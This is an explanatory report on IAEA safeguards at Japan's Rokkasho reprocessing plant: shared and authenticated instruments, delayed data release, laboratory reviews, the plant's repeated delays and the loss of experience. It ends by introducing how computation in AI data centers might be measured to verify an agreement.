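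The Nuclear Material Control Center compares JNFL's figures with the inspectors' results. Suppose JNFL declares 2.00 g of plutonium per litre and the inspectors find 1.98 g. If each laboratory has an error of 0.3%, the expected disagreement is about 0.4%, so this 1% difference is suspicious but could still be chance. If JNFL's figure is 1% higher in sample after sample, one of the laboratories almost certainly has a problem.

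Comparing numbers is not enough to find the cause, so since 2012 JNFL, the IAEA and Japanese authorities have carried out technical reviews of JNFL's analyses. Specialists check whether JNFL has kept earlier promises to improve, examine its quality system and watch demonstrations of the work. They also study the laboratory's own results and its performance in comparisons with other laboratories. The aim is to confirm that the methods are reliable and meet the latest international target values for accuracy.

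Sato and colleagues, who include staff from JNFL, the IAEA and the Japanese inspectorates, report that the reviews produced recommendations for JNFL's improvement plan. The Nuclear Regulation Authority expects periodic follow-up even after commercial operation begins. This seems wise, because a laboratory that performs well with a few samples may struggle when hundreds arrive under time pressure. But the reviews cannot replace independent samples. JNFL's staff know when the specialists are watching, so a good demonstration does not prove that they analysed all the other samples honestly.

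### Staying ready without a full flow of samples

The On-Site Laboratory has existed for more than 20 years without commercial operation at the plant, but its chemists have had some real material to work with. The 256 samples in the test of the substitute method came from Rokkasho over eight years, an average of 32 a year. That figure understates the laboratory's workload, because it analysed other samples too. But if inspectors took 20 samples at each of three inventory checks a month, those checks alone would produce 720 a year.

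Comparisons with other laboratories help to maintain accuracy, but they give little practice in handling many urgent samples. Equipment also needs maintenance even when the plant is not running. In July 2022 the Nuclear Material Control Center asked the regulator to approve changes to its safety rules for a reorganisation planned for later that fiscal year. The center's *組織改正に係る変更内容等について*, a notice explaining the changes, states that the IAEA had asked for higher-quality analysis. The center decided to strengthen equipment maintenance and reorganise the analytical work at Rokkasho and Tokai so that its chemists could specialise more. The request suggests that the IAEA wanted more than the existing organisation was providing, though it does not mean that the earlier results were unreliable.

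On 11 November 2025, the Nuclear Material Control Center held an emergency drill based on an imagined accident during sample analysis at the On-Site Laboratory, according to its published summary, *防災訓練実施結果の原子力規制委員会への報告について* (2026). The drill lasted two and a half hours, including the discussion afterwards.

The On-Site Laboratory would need investment even if it were used regularly. Euratom has a similar laboratory at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague, where chemists also use the hybrid X-ray method. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says it needs continued refurbishment of its infrastructure and instruments to maintain the quality of its work. Rokkasho's chemists also have ageing equipment, and most of them will have had far less chance to work at the pace a running plant demands.

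## Instruments shared by the operator, Japan and the IAEA

The IAEA and Japan also share equipment outside the On-Site Laboratory. Ehinger and Johnson list the users of 18 safeguards systems at Rokkasho. Of these, 17 are joint-use instruments, meaning that at least two of the IAEA, the state inspectorate and JNFL use their data. The parties hoped that sharing would save money and space, but it also gave the Japanese state, and in some cases JNFL, access to instruments that the IAEA uses to check on them.

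### Why the parties chose to share

Johnson and Ehinger write that the IAEA cannot afford all the accounting and safeguards equipment that a large commercial reprocessing plant needs, so the state and the operator must pay part of the cost. This does not explain why they should also receive the data, since JNFL or the Japanese government could in principle buy a detector that only the IAEA can read.

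The lack of space is a better reason to share instruments. An instrument that monitors a shielded cell needs a way through the wall, cables, and a position that technicians can reach. At Rokkasho, four units with cameras and radiation detectors reach through the cell walls to track fuel assemblies into the shear. If the IAEA and the state inspectorate had each installed their own set, JNFL would have needed room for eight units, probably with eight openings in the shielding. Each extra opening weakens the shielding and gives inspectors another possible diversion route to check.

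The IAEA and the state inspectorate also have nearly the same task. The Nuclear Material Control Center says its inspectors work in the field at the same time as the IAEA's and use the same detectors, cameras and seals. Both check, for instance, whether a canister of MOX powder reached the store unopened, and a second camera beside the first would only show the same corridor. The LASCAR forum had accepted joint use to save space and money, provided the instruments had authentication.

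### Who uses which instrument

Most of the systems serve the two inspectorates but not JNFL:

| Users | Number of systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA only | 1 | Portable scale and detector for uranium bottles |
| IAEA and state inspectorate | 12 | Neutron detectors for canisters of vitrified waste |
| IAEA, state inspectorate and JNFL | 5 | Neutron detectors on the MOX glove boxes |

The IAEA relies on JNFL and the state inspector even when it uses its own instrument. JNFL provides the rack that holds the uranium bottle during the measurement. The IAEA inspector tells JNFL, through the state inspector, which bottles have been chosen, so both know this before the IAEA measures them.

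The detectors for vitrified waste are independent of JNFL, but both inspectorates rely on the same neutron counts.

JNFL uses the glove-box detectors. If it based its declared inventory on them, any detector errors would appear in both the declaration and the inspectors' check, as can happen with a shared laboratory instrument.

The users of an instrument do not always own it. The sampling system, for example, belongs to JNFL.

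### How sharing could mislead the IAEA

An operator that sees inspection data before making its declaration can fit the declaration to the data. Suppose the glove boxes should hold 40 kg of plutonium according to the books, but someone has secretly removed 3 kg. If JNFL declares the true 37 kg, 3 kg will be unaccounted for. If it declares 40 kg, the inspectors' reading will probably be lower and expose the false figure.

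But the inspectors' reading also has an error. Suppose the reading is 39 kg this month. If JNFL sees that figure before making its declaration, it can declare 39 kg too, which matches the inspectors' measurement and leaves only 1 kg unaccounted for. JNFL can use early access to the reading to learn how much of the loss the measurement error will hide.

Early access would do harm even if JNFL were honest. Its staff might see that their figure differed from the inspectors', assume they had made a mistake, and change their figure to match. If the inspectors' instrument was faulty, nobody would find out. Inspectors might notice that the figures agreed too well, because two independent measurements with random errors of 1 kg each should typically differ by about 1.4 kg. But a dishonest operator could add small differences to make its figures look independent.

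The state presents a different problem because its inspectors are legitimate users of the instruments. They know where the equipment is, what it records and when it breaks down. Ehinger and Johnson require that the state be unable to help the operator defeat the instruments or the IAEA's investigation of a discrepancy.

The investigation matters because it may begin long after JNFL has made its declaration. The IAEA might ask, for example, why a transfer between two tanks was 60 litres short. If Japanese officials had told JNFL that a camera in the area was out of order that day, JNFL could invent an explanation that a working camera would have disproved. Keeping outsiders away from the data would not prevent this.

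### Protecting the instrument and the cable

Ehinger and Johnson want unattended instruments to provide the same assurance that banks and intelligence services expect when they receive sensitive information. This is harder to achieve at Rokkasho because the IAEA's equipment stands in a plant that belongs to the company under inspection, while a bank normally controls the building where it keeps its computers.

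One way to protect the electronics is to put them in a tamper-indicating enclosure, a box that shows visible damage if someone forces it open. A seal on the lid shows whether anyone has opened the box normally. The enclosure and seal are meant to ensure that an intrusion leaves evidence, so they do not have to keep a determined person out.

Inspectors still have to look for that evidence. If they examined a seal every three months, they would discover a break about six weeks after it happened, on average, which is longer than the one-month deadline for separated plutonium. A camera or motion sensor near the box can alert them sooner. The box and seal don't protect equipment outside the box, such as JNFL's dip tubes and air supply.

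Data also need protection on the way from the sensor to the computer. The IAEA can run the cable through a protective conduit and test it with portable equipment. For an optical fibre, inspectors can use an instrument that sends a pulse of light down the fibre and times the reflections:

d = v · t / 2

Here d is the distance to whatever caused the reflection, t is the time until the reflection returns, and v is the speed of light in the glass, about 200,000 km per second. A reflection that returns after one microsecond comes from a point 100 metres away. If the original test showed no connector there, inspectors have a specific place to look for a repair or a tap. The test shows whether the cable has changed, but it can't identify the data that passed through it earlier.

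### Signing and encrypting the data

A digital signature protects the data from undetected changes. A small computer inside the sealed box uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each record. The recipient checks it with a matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. If someone changes a reading from 37 kg to 40 kg, the check fails. If each record also includes the time and a serial number, inspectors can tell when a record is missing or someone has replaced it with an old one.

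Ehinger and Johnson list "sign and forward" among the software protections. Signing the data before forwarding them suits joint use because the IAEA can verify a record even if it arrives through someone else's computer. If the state inspectorate receives the data first and passes them on, the IAEA can detect any change.

A valid signature proves that the record came from a device with the right key and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the sensor was correctly calibrated or measuring the right tank. Anyone who controls the key can sign false data. The IAEA therefore has to know who created the keys and who can use them, especially if the state inspectorate or JNFL maintains the instrument.

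Encryption has another purpose, which is to hide data from anyone without the key. It lets the IAEA send readings through a cable in JNFL's building without JNFL seeing them. Encryption alone does not prove where a reading came from, so inspectors also need a signature or similar protection. Some standards combine the two, including IPsec, which is widely used to protect internet traffic and which Ehinger and Johnson also list.

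Different passwords can give users different levels of access. For example, a JNFL technician could see that a detector had lost power without seeing how much plutonium it had measured.

### Holding results back until JNFL has declared

The most direct protection against a declaration fitted to the data is to delay access to the data. Under IAEA policy, neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the agency's verification data before the operator has submitted its declaration. The state has to wait because it could pass the data to the operator. Software can enforce the delay on a shared instrument by releasing data to the IAEA immediately and to the operator and the state later.

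If the delay works, the IAEA knows that JNFL prepared its figures without seeing the inspectors' results. JNFL can still make a false declaration, but it has to guess what the instruments recorded.

The policy puts pressure on JNFL to declare its figures quickly. If JNFL took eight days to calculate them for one of the inventory checks held every ten days, the state inspectorate would have only two days with the shared data before the next check. Johnson and Ehinger therefore want JNFL's measurement and reporting system to be as efficient and responsive as possible.

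Delayed release cannot work for every instrument. At roughly 80 tanks, inspectors copy JNFL's own signals, and JNFL needs those readings immediately to run the process safely. The inspectors can withhold only their alarm limits and analysis. Delayed release works much better for the 12 most important tanks, where the inspectorates have separate gauges.

The delay also does little to protect a later investigation, because the state inspectorate needs the data to reach its own conclusion once JNFL has made its declaration. The IAEA could withhold some results until it had resolved a discrepancy, but the state inspectorate would then have to work without them. Any rule for sharing the data therefore either takes some independence from the IAEA or leaves the state inspectorate with less information.

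### Testing by outsiders and unannounced checks

The designers of a security measure may overlook its weaknesses. Johnson and Ehinger want third parties to test every system for vulnerabilities, including those that only the IAEA uses. The testers try to defeat the protection and report any weaknesses they find, so that the developers can fix them before the instrument is installed in the plant.

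A successful test shows only that a particular group of specialists could not defeat that version of the equipment with the time and information they had. The IAEA would also need to repeat at least part of the test after replacing a computer or changing the software, which happens many times during the life of a plant.

Unannounced checks show whether the data match what is physically in the plant at that moment, regardless of who holds the keys. Portable pressure gauges, random samples and short-notice visits all serve this purpose.

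Inspectors can test a radiation detector with a radioactive source of known strength, which they keep under seal. If the source should produce 1,000 counts a second, the detector should record about 100,000 counts in 100 seconds, with a random error of √100,000, or roughly 316 counts (0.3%). Once the inspectors had allowed for the source's natural decay, a result 3% too low would be a clear sign that something had changed. The test checks the detector, the electronics and the cable together, but it cannot show that the detector worked properly earlier.

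### What sharing cost at Rokkasho

Most of the systems at Rokkasho had few of these protections at first, and adding them later was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson say early consultation and valid vulnerability testing would have prevented this. A year later, they wrote slightly more cautiously that these steps could have avoided much of the retrofitting.

JNFL has a system that uses neutrons and gamma rays to measure plutonium in waste drums from the MOX conversion process. The inspectorates originally planned to share it but could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Instead, they remeasure a random selection of drums with their own gamma-ray method, which does not rely on JNFL to declare the plutonium's isotopic composition.

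The decision looks sensible. Suppose someone hid 100 g of plutonium in each of 80 drums, 8 kg in total, and mixed them with 720 ordinary drums. Inspectors who remeasured 30 of the 800 at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 80. At 15 minutes a drum, the measurements would take seven and a half hours. Authenticating JNFL's system would have provided data on every drum, but the inspectors did not need that much. They could not do the same inside a process cell, because nobody can bring a portable detector there.

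After this experience, Ehinger and Johnson highly recommended that the IAEA, the state and the operator each have independent systems "wherever possible". They thought it might have been more practical and less expensive for the IAEA to own and control the equipment. In 2010 they wrote only that independent systems "may be a better choice when possible". They did not explain the softer wording, but had already accepted in 2009 that the parties would always have to share some instruments for lack of space.

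Ehinger and Johnson's cost argument for sharing is plausible but incomplete, because the parties at Rokkasho added authentication to the shared instruments late. Suppose an instrument costs 100 million yen, and authentication costs another 30 million if the designers include it from the start. One shared instrument then costs 130 million yen, compared with 200 million for two separate ones. If the parties add authentication later for 120 million, the shared instrument costs 220 million and the saving disappears. Separate instruments would also need some protection, since they would still be in JNFL's building. Ehinger and Johnson give no actual costs, so there is no way to tell whether sharing would have been cheaper at Rokkasho if the parties had planned authentication properly.

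### The case for sharing

Operators and state authorities have good reasons to disagree with the recommendation. Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge that inspectors' requirements can force an operator to change its process design, install equipment, adjust its tests and calibrations, and disrupt its schedule. A second or third set of instruments would presumably add to that burden, because each set would need installation, calibration and repair, sometimes in areas where workers receive a radiation dose.

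Japan's state inspectorate has its own duty to verify JNFL's accounts, so it should have access to the best evidence. If only the IAEA could read the instruments, Japan would have to buy its own or accept the agency's results without being able to check them.

In *J-MOX Project*, which covers the neighbouring MOX fuel plant, Chew, Emmer and colleagues argue most strongly for sharing instruments. They say such a large and complex facility cannot be safeguarded without an integrated approach and shared resources. They also argue that unattended systems make inspection less intrusive while the plant is running, and that standard components reduce the cost of installation and maintenance.

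This is a practical argument from people who have to make the equipment work, and its strongest point is that some places have room for only one instrument. But parties can share money, staff and buildings without sharing every measurement. Chew and colleagues do not compare the cost of joint and separate instruments, and standard components would save money in either case.

### What changed at the J-MOX plant

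The new plant, called J-MOX, will automatically turn MOX powder from the reprocessing plant into fuel assemblies. It will be able to process up to 130 tonnes of heavy metal (uranium and plutonium) a year. The IAEA and its partners plan more than 20 unattended measurement systems and more than 50 cameras there. They are still sharing instruments, and have tried to organise the sharing better.

The IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL each own some of the shared instruments. Each owner maintains its instruments and hires its own contractors to develop and build them. Every shared instrument has to meet the IAEA's requirements for joint use, whoever owns it. Dividing ownership this way makes it clearer who is responsible for repairs, but it means that the IAEA will depend on some instruments that belong to JNFL.

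A joint technical committee has existed since early 2006, more than four years before construction began. It includes the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office, the Nuclear Material Control Center and JNFL. For shared equipment and software, the committee must approve the requirements, the conceptual design, the test plans and the results before the developers start the next stage. The IAEA can therefore demand authentication before anyone builds the instrument, which it failed to do for most systems at Rokkasho.

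The committee also creates a risk, because representatives of the state and JNFL learn in great detail how the equipment works. The IAEA can reduce this risk by making security depend on things it does not have to reveal, such as its keys, alarm limits and the timing of its checks.

Some of the instruments are improved versions of ones that inspectors already use at the MOX fuel plant in Tokai, where about 70 kg of plutonium once went unaccounted for. The parties can therefore correct known faults before installation. Standard designs for components and data software also make it easier to connect systems from different suppliers.

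Authentication remains difficult for at least one important system. JNFL has hired Los Alamos National Laboratory to develop detectors that measure the plutonium left in the J-MOX glove boxes. The IAEA needs a secure way to split the signals and authenticate its copy, and it has asked the United States to let Los Alamos help find a cheaper method that keeps the agency in control of authentication. Los Alamos knows the detectors better than anyone, but it would then be helping both the operator and the inspectors, so a vulnerability test by another organisation would be especially valuable.

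Installing equipment at J-MOX has also been difficult. To choose positions for equipment before the rooms exist, JNFL gives IAEA staff virtual tours of a three-dimensional model during video meetings, which the parties have held every two weeks since 2023. But the IAEA cannot install its equipment until the Nuclear Regulation Authority completes its safety reviews. JNFL has to store anything that arrives early, and the hardware and software may become outdated before the plant opens. Chew and colleagues are less worried about the cameras, because the IAEA can use them elsewhere and buy replacements later.

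JNFL began building J-MOX in October 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and resumed work on the main building in September 2022. Construction was about 17% complete at the end of July 2024, according to Aomori Prefecture. World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024) reports that in August 2024 JNFL postponed completion from the first half of fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027.

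A 2026 Japan Atomic Energy Commission paper listed the J-MOX design and construction plans as still under review and showed no fuel production before April 2029. The first fuel, which JNFL still expects in fiscal 2030, should contain 2 tonnes of plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. That date also depends on the reprocessing plant, which has to supply the powder. Saitama Shimbun reported in June 2026 that JNFL had finished explaining the reprocessing plant's design to the regulator more than six months late, and that it was unclear when the review would end. Inspectors will not learn how well the joint committee's shared instruments work in a running plant until J-MOX produces fuel, when the committee will be about 24 years old.

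## Active testing and the delayed start of operations

JNFL has so far run the reprocessing plant only in tests. It commissioned the plant in stages, as builders of chemical plants usually do, starting with liquids that do little harm if they leak. It first ran water through the pipes, then chemicals such as nitric acid and solvent, then uranium that had never been in a reactor, and finally spent fuel. Safeguards staff could check something new at each stage, but they lost access to the process cells once spent fuel was introduced.

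### From water to spent fuel

While the tanks held only water, people could still enter the cells. Staff could pour in known volumes, compare them with the gauge readings, and go in to fix any faults. They also found air trapped around the dip tubes in the input accountability tank before the first spent fuel arrived, when workers could still cut away the sheaths that caused it.

Water is a poor test of a density gauge because its density is always close to 1,000 kg per cubic metre. Staff could check the gauge over a wider range with acid of several strengths. Testing whether acid and solvent mix and separate as designed in the extraction columns also requires both liquids.

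The uranium stage brought the first nuclear material into the process. JNFL could practise declaring real quantities, and inspectors could practise sampling the material and comparing the results with JNFL's declarations. But fresh uranium contains no plutonium or curium and emits few neutrons, so most of the neutron detectors had almost nothing to count.

Testing those detectors properly required spent fuel, which supplied hulls carrying curium and powder containing plutonium. It also provided the laboratory with input solutions containing over 100 times as much uranium as plutonium by weight. Once the plant was processing spent fuel, nobody could enter the first process cells to repair an inaccurate instrument.

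### What happened during active testing

Inspectors began applying safeguards to the plant on 31 March 2006, when JNFL began active testing. JNFL ran the tests in five steps and processed about 425 tonnes of fuel. At the expected yield of 8 kg per tonne, that fuel contained about 3.4 tonnes of plutonium, or 425 significant quantities. *Rokkasho Redux*, Tatsujiro Suzuki's critical history of the project, dates these tests to 2006–2008, so JNFL took up to three years to process about as much fuel as the plant should handle in just over six months at full capacity.

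The inspectors used the tests to calibrate equipment that needs real plutonium, including the neutron detectors on the glove boxes. The high-accuracy tank gauges also reached their volume uncertainty of 0.05% during commissioning. In their 2009 history, Ehinger and Johnson describe the instruments in much more detail than the results, so it is hard to tell from their account how well the neutron detectors performed.

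The IAEA approved an "integrated safeguards approach" for Rokkasho on 4 June 2008, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. The agency uses integrated safeguards in countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then replace some routine inspections with less predictable ones. The IAEA approved the approach after about two years of testing, but without any experience of the plant operating at full throughput.

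JNFL had completed most of the test programme by then, but it never finished the rest. Aomori Prefecture put active testing at about 96% complete at the end of July 2024, more than 18 years after it began. The main construction work was about 99% complete. Neither percentage is a good guide to the time remaining, because the unfinished part included some of the hardest work.

### The glass furnace

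The first serious obstacle was the furnace that turns high-level liquid waste into glass. Mihama no Kai (2025), a Japanese anti-nuclear group, reports that JNFL began the vitrification tests on 4 November 2007 and had to stop on 27 December, after ruthenium and other metals related to platinum had built up in the furnace from the waste. These metals hardly dissolve in molten glass. They are also heavy and conduct electricity, so when they settle, they can disturb the heating and make the glass harder to pour.

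JNFL took years to find a way to run the furnace. It ran more tests from December 2012 to May 2013, and in July 2013 it told the regulator that it had solved the problems and was ready for the official inspection. But by then Japan was changing its safety rules. According to Mihama no Kai, the regulator considers that JNFL's report predates the company's application under the new rules and is not relevant to it. The regulator also considers the vitrification inspection to have been suspended since the furnace stopped in 2007.

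The furnace also affects safeguards because the IAEA cannot end safeguards on the plutonium in high-level waste until the waste is in glass. Until then, inspectors have to keep track of the liquid. JNFL still has liquid waste from active testing, which it wants to vitrify before it starts on new fuel. The delay has also left the detectors for finished canisters with far less to measure than their designers expected.

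### New rules after Fukushima

Rokkasho's longest delay came from the safety rules that followed the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011. According to JNFL's slides for a February 2026 meeting in Aomori, the rules took effect in 2013, JNFL obtained permission for its revised plans in 2020, and the regulator has been reviewing the detailed design since 2021. JNFL had applied for that permission in January 2014, according to Mihama no Kai. It has therefore spent more than 12 years in safety reviews, at least four times as long as it spent processing fuel.

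The rules require JNFL to show that the plant can withstand earthquakes, tornadoes, volcanic ash, fires, flooding and aircraft crashes, and that staff could cope with a severe accident. This takes a lot of work because the plant is so large. JNFL's progress report *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年6月8日時点）* (2026) lists 2,508 pieces of equipment, 14,215 sections of pipe and 199 valves in one part of the design review.

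JNFL also made the review longer than necessary. Suzuki quotes the regulator as saying in November 2023 that the company "does not understand the contents of the permit well enough" to confirm on site that its design was adequate. The regulator also complained that JNFL had not visited the site, and told it to improve immediately. An applicant that has not compared its documents with the building is likely to have to correct them after submission.

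JNFL attributed its 2024 postponement partly to changes in the earthquake analysis. The site is large and has many buildings, and JNFL had divided it into western, central and eastern parts and used an average ground model for each. The motion assumed at the base of a building affects the calculated forces on the tanks and pipes inside it, so if the ground model changes, engineers may have to redo many other calculations.

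Suzuki sees deeper causes in the way Japan organised the project. Many of JNFL's senior managers come from the power companies that own it and may know little about reprocessing. The technology came from several suppliers, which made it harder to manage. He also argues that the project has no independent oversight, and that the utilities' customers cover its costs through a reprocessing fee, which they pay whether or not the plant runs. Suzuki wants Japan to close the plant, and he does not show how much each cause contributed. But his point about the fee is persuasive, because JNFL would have had a stronger reason to hurry if its income had depended on processing fuel.

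The table gives the main targets from Suzuki, Nuclear Engineering International and World Nuclear News, but leaves out most of the postponements. Suzuki counts 26 postponements by the end of 2022, and the one in August 2024 was the 27th. Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March.

| When JNFL had this target | Completion due |
|---|---|
| Start of construction, 1993 | 1997 |
| Before the 2022 postponement | First half of fiscal 2022 |
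| After the 2022 postponement | First half of fiscal 2024 |
| Since 29 August 2024 | Fiscal 2026, by the end of March 2027 |

### The position in 2026

JNFL distinguishes the plant's completion from the start of operation, according to FoE Japan's questionnaire to the authorities (August 2026). The plant is complete when JNFL receives the regulator's confirmation that the finished plant has passed its inspections. Operation starts later, when JNFL begins to shear spent fuel again.

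In May 2026, the national government and Aomori's governor publicly disagreed about when the plant would be completed. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quotes the governor, Soichiro Miyashita, as saying that completion "will definitely be delayed" again. The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that the deadline had not changed.

On 8 June JNFL finished its first full explanation of the design to the regulator. Its progress report shows that at that meeting alone it presented results for 2,478 of the 2,508 pieces of equipment and 14,204 of the 14,215 pipe sections. The regulator could hardly have examined them all in one session. JNFL still had to put the details into supporting documents and submit an amended application, which it expected to spend three to four months preparing.

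Two weeks later Kansai Electric Power, which needs somewhere to send its fuel, said there were no major open issues and that the fiscal 2026 target stood. On 3 July an official from the government's energy agency visited Governor Miyashita and told him that completion might be late. Miyashita asked for a new schedule that JNFL was more likely to meet, according to a Kyodo report in Saitama Shimbun.

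The utilities then began sending extra staff as an emergency measure on 27 July and had added about 30 by 6 August, according to minutes published with JNFL's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年7月28日時点）* (2026). By then JNFL had submitted 44 of 56 supporting documents on the ground and earthquakes, and 9 of 13 on volcanoes. Its timetable for the documents ran into December, and the entries from September onwards were provisional. JNFL promised to tell Aomori promptly if it had to change the completion schedule, but gave no new date.

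The Nuclear Regulation Authority's latest published review meeting was on 7 September. In its slides for the meeting, JNFL said it had no earlier application to copy, because a reprocessing plant differs so much from a power reactor. According to the meeting record, the regulator told JNFL to keep explaining its supporting documents in preparation for the amended application. It also asked for more work on the inspections and on a plan to run parts of the plant before completion. The record does not mention a new completion date.

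The formal target is therefore still March 2027, but JNFL is very unlikely to meet it. After submitting the amended application, JNFL needs the regulator's approval, new operating safety rules, construction work, emergency drills and a long series of inspections. In early September, it had not yet submitted the application and had less than seven months left for all this.

### Running the plant before it is complete

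Before the plant is completed, JNFL wants to start processing the solutions and waste left from active testing. It had planned to do this between completion and the first shearing, but changed its mind after the regulator discussed the risk of keeping so much liquid waste. The regulator's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said at a press conference on 29 July that vitrification before completion was unnecessary, according to FoE Japan's questionnaire. In September the regulator was still asking JNFL to work out which procedures would apply.

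The order also matters to the IAEA. If JNFL moves old solution through the plant before completion, the tank monitors, samples and software will have to be ready earlier than they would be for the first commercial fuel. But inspectors could then practice with radioactive liquid and modest amounts of plutonium, and check whether their alarm limits still suit the plant before large quantities begin to flow.

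The safety regulator faces a problem similar to the IAEA's at the closed cells. For process lines already in use, JNFL proposes to rely on past inspection results and maintenance records, and to pass liquid through the lines to check for leaks. For idle lines, it wants to use liquid wherever possible. On 7 September the regulator asked JNFL for more detail about where it would replace real inspections with alternatives, and told it to consider doing more real inspections.

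A leak test with liquid can also help safeguards inspectors, because it would reveal an open branch in a line, though not a branch whose valve was shut that day. The furnace inspection will be less informative, because JNFL now plans to look for leaks there with simulated waste, which is safer than real waste but cannot test a detector that counts neutrons from curium. A year earlier, JNFL had told Mihama no Kai it would use real waste.

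### Verifying a plant that is waiting

Although JNFL has stopped separating plutonium, the IAEA cannot leave Rokkasho, because the spent fuel stored there still contains plutonium. Jiji Press' *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (2025) reports that the plant holds 2,968 tonnes of spent fuel. At 8 kg of plutonium per tonne, the fuel contains almost 24 tonnes, or about 3,000 significant quantities. Suzuki gives the capacity of the storage pools as 3,000 tonnes, so they are practically full. Aomori Prefecture recorded no deliveries and no reprocessing between April and July 2024.

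Inspectors have to meet a three-month deadline for this fuel and a one-month deadline for the MOX powder from active testing. The cameras, seals and detectors in the stores therefore have to work throughout the delay, even though the plant earns nothing from reprocessing. The utilities' fee supports JNFL, but the IAEA depends on contributions from its member states, so each year of delay takes money and inspectors it could use elsewhere.

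The amount of plutonium in storage also falls over time, because plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of 14.3 years. If this isotope made up a tenth of the 3.4 tonnes from active testing, about 62% of it would decay in 20 years. That would reduce the stored plutonium by about 210 kg, or 26 significant quantities, even if no one removed any.

Accountants can correct for this if they know the original composition. An error of 1% in the share of plutonium-241 would make the correction wrong by only about 2 kg. Forgetting to correct the composition used in a neutron measurement would be worse. A canister that once held 10 kg of plutonium, including 2.4 kg of plutonium-240 and 1 kg of plutonium-241, would hold 9.4 kg after 20 years. The neutron count would hardly change, because the neutrons come mostly from plutonium-240, which decays very slowly. If inspectors still assumed a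 plutonium-240 share of 24%, they would calculate 10 kg. Someone could then take 0.6 kg, and the measurement would match the correct book figure of 9.4 kg.

The gamma-ray detectors beside the neutron counter check the composition, so competent inspectors should catch the mistake. The example shows why a sealed store still needs accurate, up-to-date accounts.

### Ageing equipment and lost experience

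The tank monitors, which needed new electronics by 2014, are the clearest documented case of equipment ageing before the plant opened. The laboratory's long wait for a full flow of samples is also documented.

Much of the rest is inference, because there appears to be no public inventory of how old each safeguards instrument is or how often it has failed. If each of the 142 glove-box detectors failed once every ten years on average, technicians would make about 300 repairs or replacements between March 2006 and October 2027, the earliest date for the first commercial fuel. The average detector would have failed about twice before starting the work for which the IAEA and its partners bought it. The real failure rate could be much lower, especially if the detectors are simple and the rooms are dry and cool.

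Computers are more likely to cause trouble than detectors. A neutron detector from 2006 may still work, but its software may not run on a computer sold in 2026. The IAEA can keep the old computer, with fewer spare parts each year and no new security updates, or replace it and rewrite the software. After a replacement, inspectors have to check that the new program recognises the same events as the old one.

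People are harder to replace. Ehinger and Johnson warned in 2009 that keeping experienced staff and an unbroken record of their work "will always remain a challenge" for the IAEA. An inspector who watched the first spent fuel go into the shear at 40 will be over 60 before JNFL shears commercial fuel. Suzuki adds that Japanese officials change posts every two or three years. At that rate, seven to ten people would have held a government post connected with the plant since 2006.

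Inspectors have probably lost some of the practical knowledge that comes from working in a running plant, because Rokkasho has not processed fuel for most of the past two decades. A written procedure can include an instruction for new inspectors to investigate when a transfer is 55 litres short, but it is less likely to mention that one particular pump used to leave 40 litres behind in cold weather. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this knowledge has been lost.

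The delay has also had some benefits. The inspectors' data system was late and would have been under great strain if JNFL had gone straight from testing to processing 800 tonnes a year. The extra time let the IAEA improve the tank monitors, review JNFL's laboratory methods and test a faster analysis on samples from the plant. These improvements do not make up for the lack of practice, but the plant would have had less mature safeguards if it had opened on schedule.

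### How much experience the tests provide

Even the 425 tonnes from active testing are a small sample for a plant of this size. At 32 kg of plutonium per batch, they would fill the input accountability tank about 106 times, compared with 200 to 250 times a year at full capacity, depending on the fuel's plutonium content. A fault affecting one batch in 300 would have about a 70% chance of never appearing during the tests, but at full capacity it would appear every 14 to 18 months on average.

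Plutonium also moved through the plant more slowly during the tests than it would at full capacity. If JNFL had spread the tests evenly from April 2006 to the end of 2008, about 13 significant quantities would have passed through each month, compared with 65 to 85 at full capacity. At that rate, inspectors would have to take samples, answer alarms and question JNFL five or six times faster, or examine less of what happened. A method that works when inspectors have a week to settle each discrepancy may fail when they have only a day.

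The tests are also an imperfect baseline for the statistics. Commissioning staff change conditions on purpose to see how a plant responds, while near-real-time accountancy and the tank alarms depend on estimates of how it behaves in normal operation. The old error estimates may be too wide because the plant was unsettled, or too narrow because the gauges and tubes were new. JNFL and the inspectors will need a new series of balances to find out, and will have to collect it while the plant is processing plutonium commercially.

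JNFL's provisional operating plan of January 2026 schedules 70 tonnes of fuel for reprocessing in fiscal 2027, 170 in fiscal 2028 and 90 in fiscal 2029. The total of 330 tonnes is less than JNFL processed during active testing. JNFL plans no reprocessing in the first half of fiscal 2029, possibly because of the replacement of the glass furnace, which it says it took into account. The planned amount then rises to 400 tonnes in fiscal 2030, half of the plant's capacity. These dates assume completion by March 2027. Even if JNFL keeps to them, inspectors will not have seen a full year at that rate until March 2031.

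## What could be measured continuously in an AI data center

The IAEA designed its system for Rokkasho around a fixed quantity, 8 kg of plutonium. An agreement on AI would need its own quantity, and inspectors could not choose their instruments until the parties had agreed on one.

AI companies run their largest models on thousands of linked chips, each specialised to do many calculations at once. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer a question. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

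### What an agreement might limit

An agreement could limit how many chips a party holds, how much computation goes into one training run, or what kind of work a data center does. To check a limit on chips, inspectors mainly have to count them. To check a limit on training runs, they have to measure computation and establish which model it went into. If the agreement allows inference but bans training, they have to tell the two apart.

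Lawmakers have already used computation as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order temporarily required reports on models above 10²⁶, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

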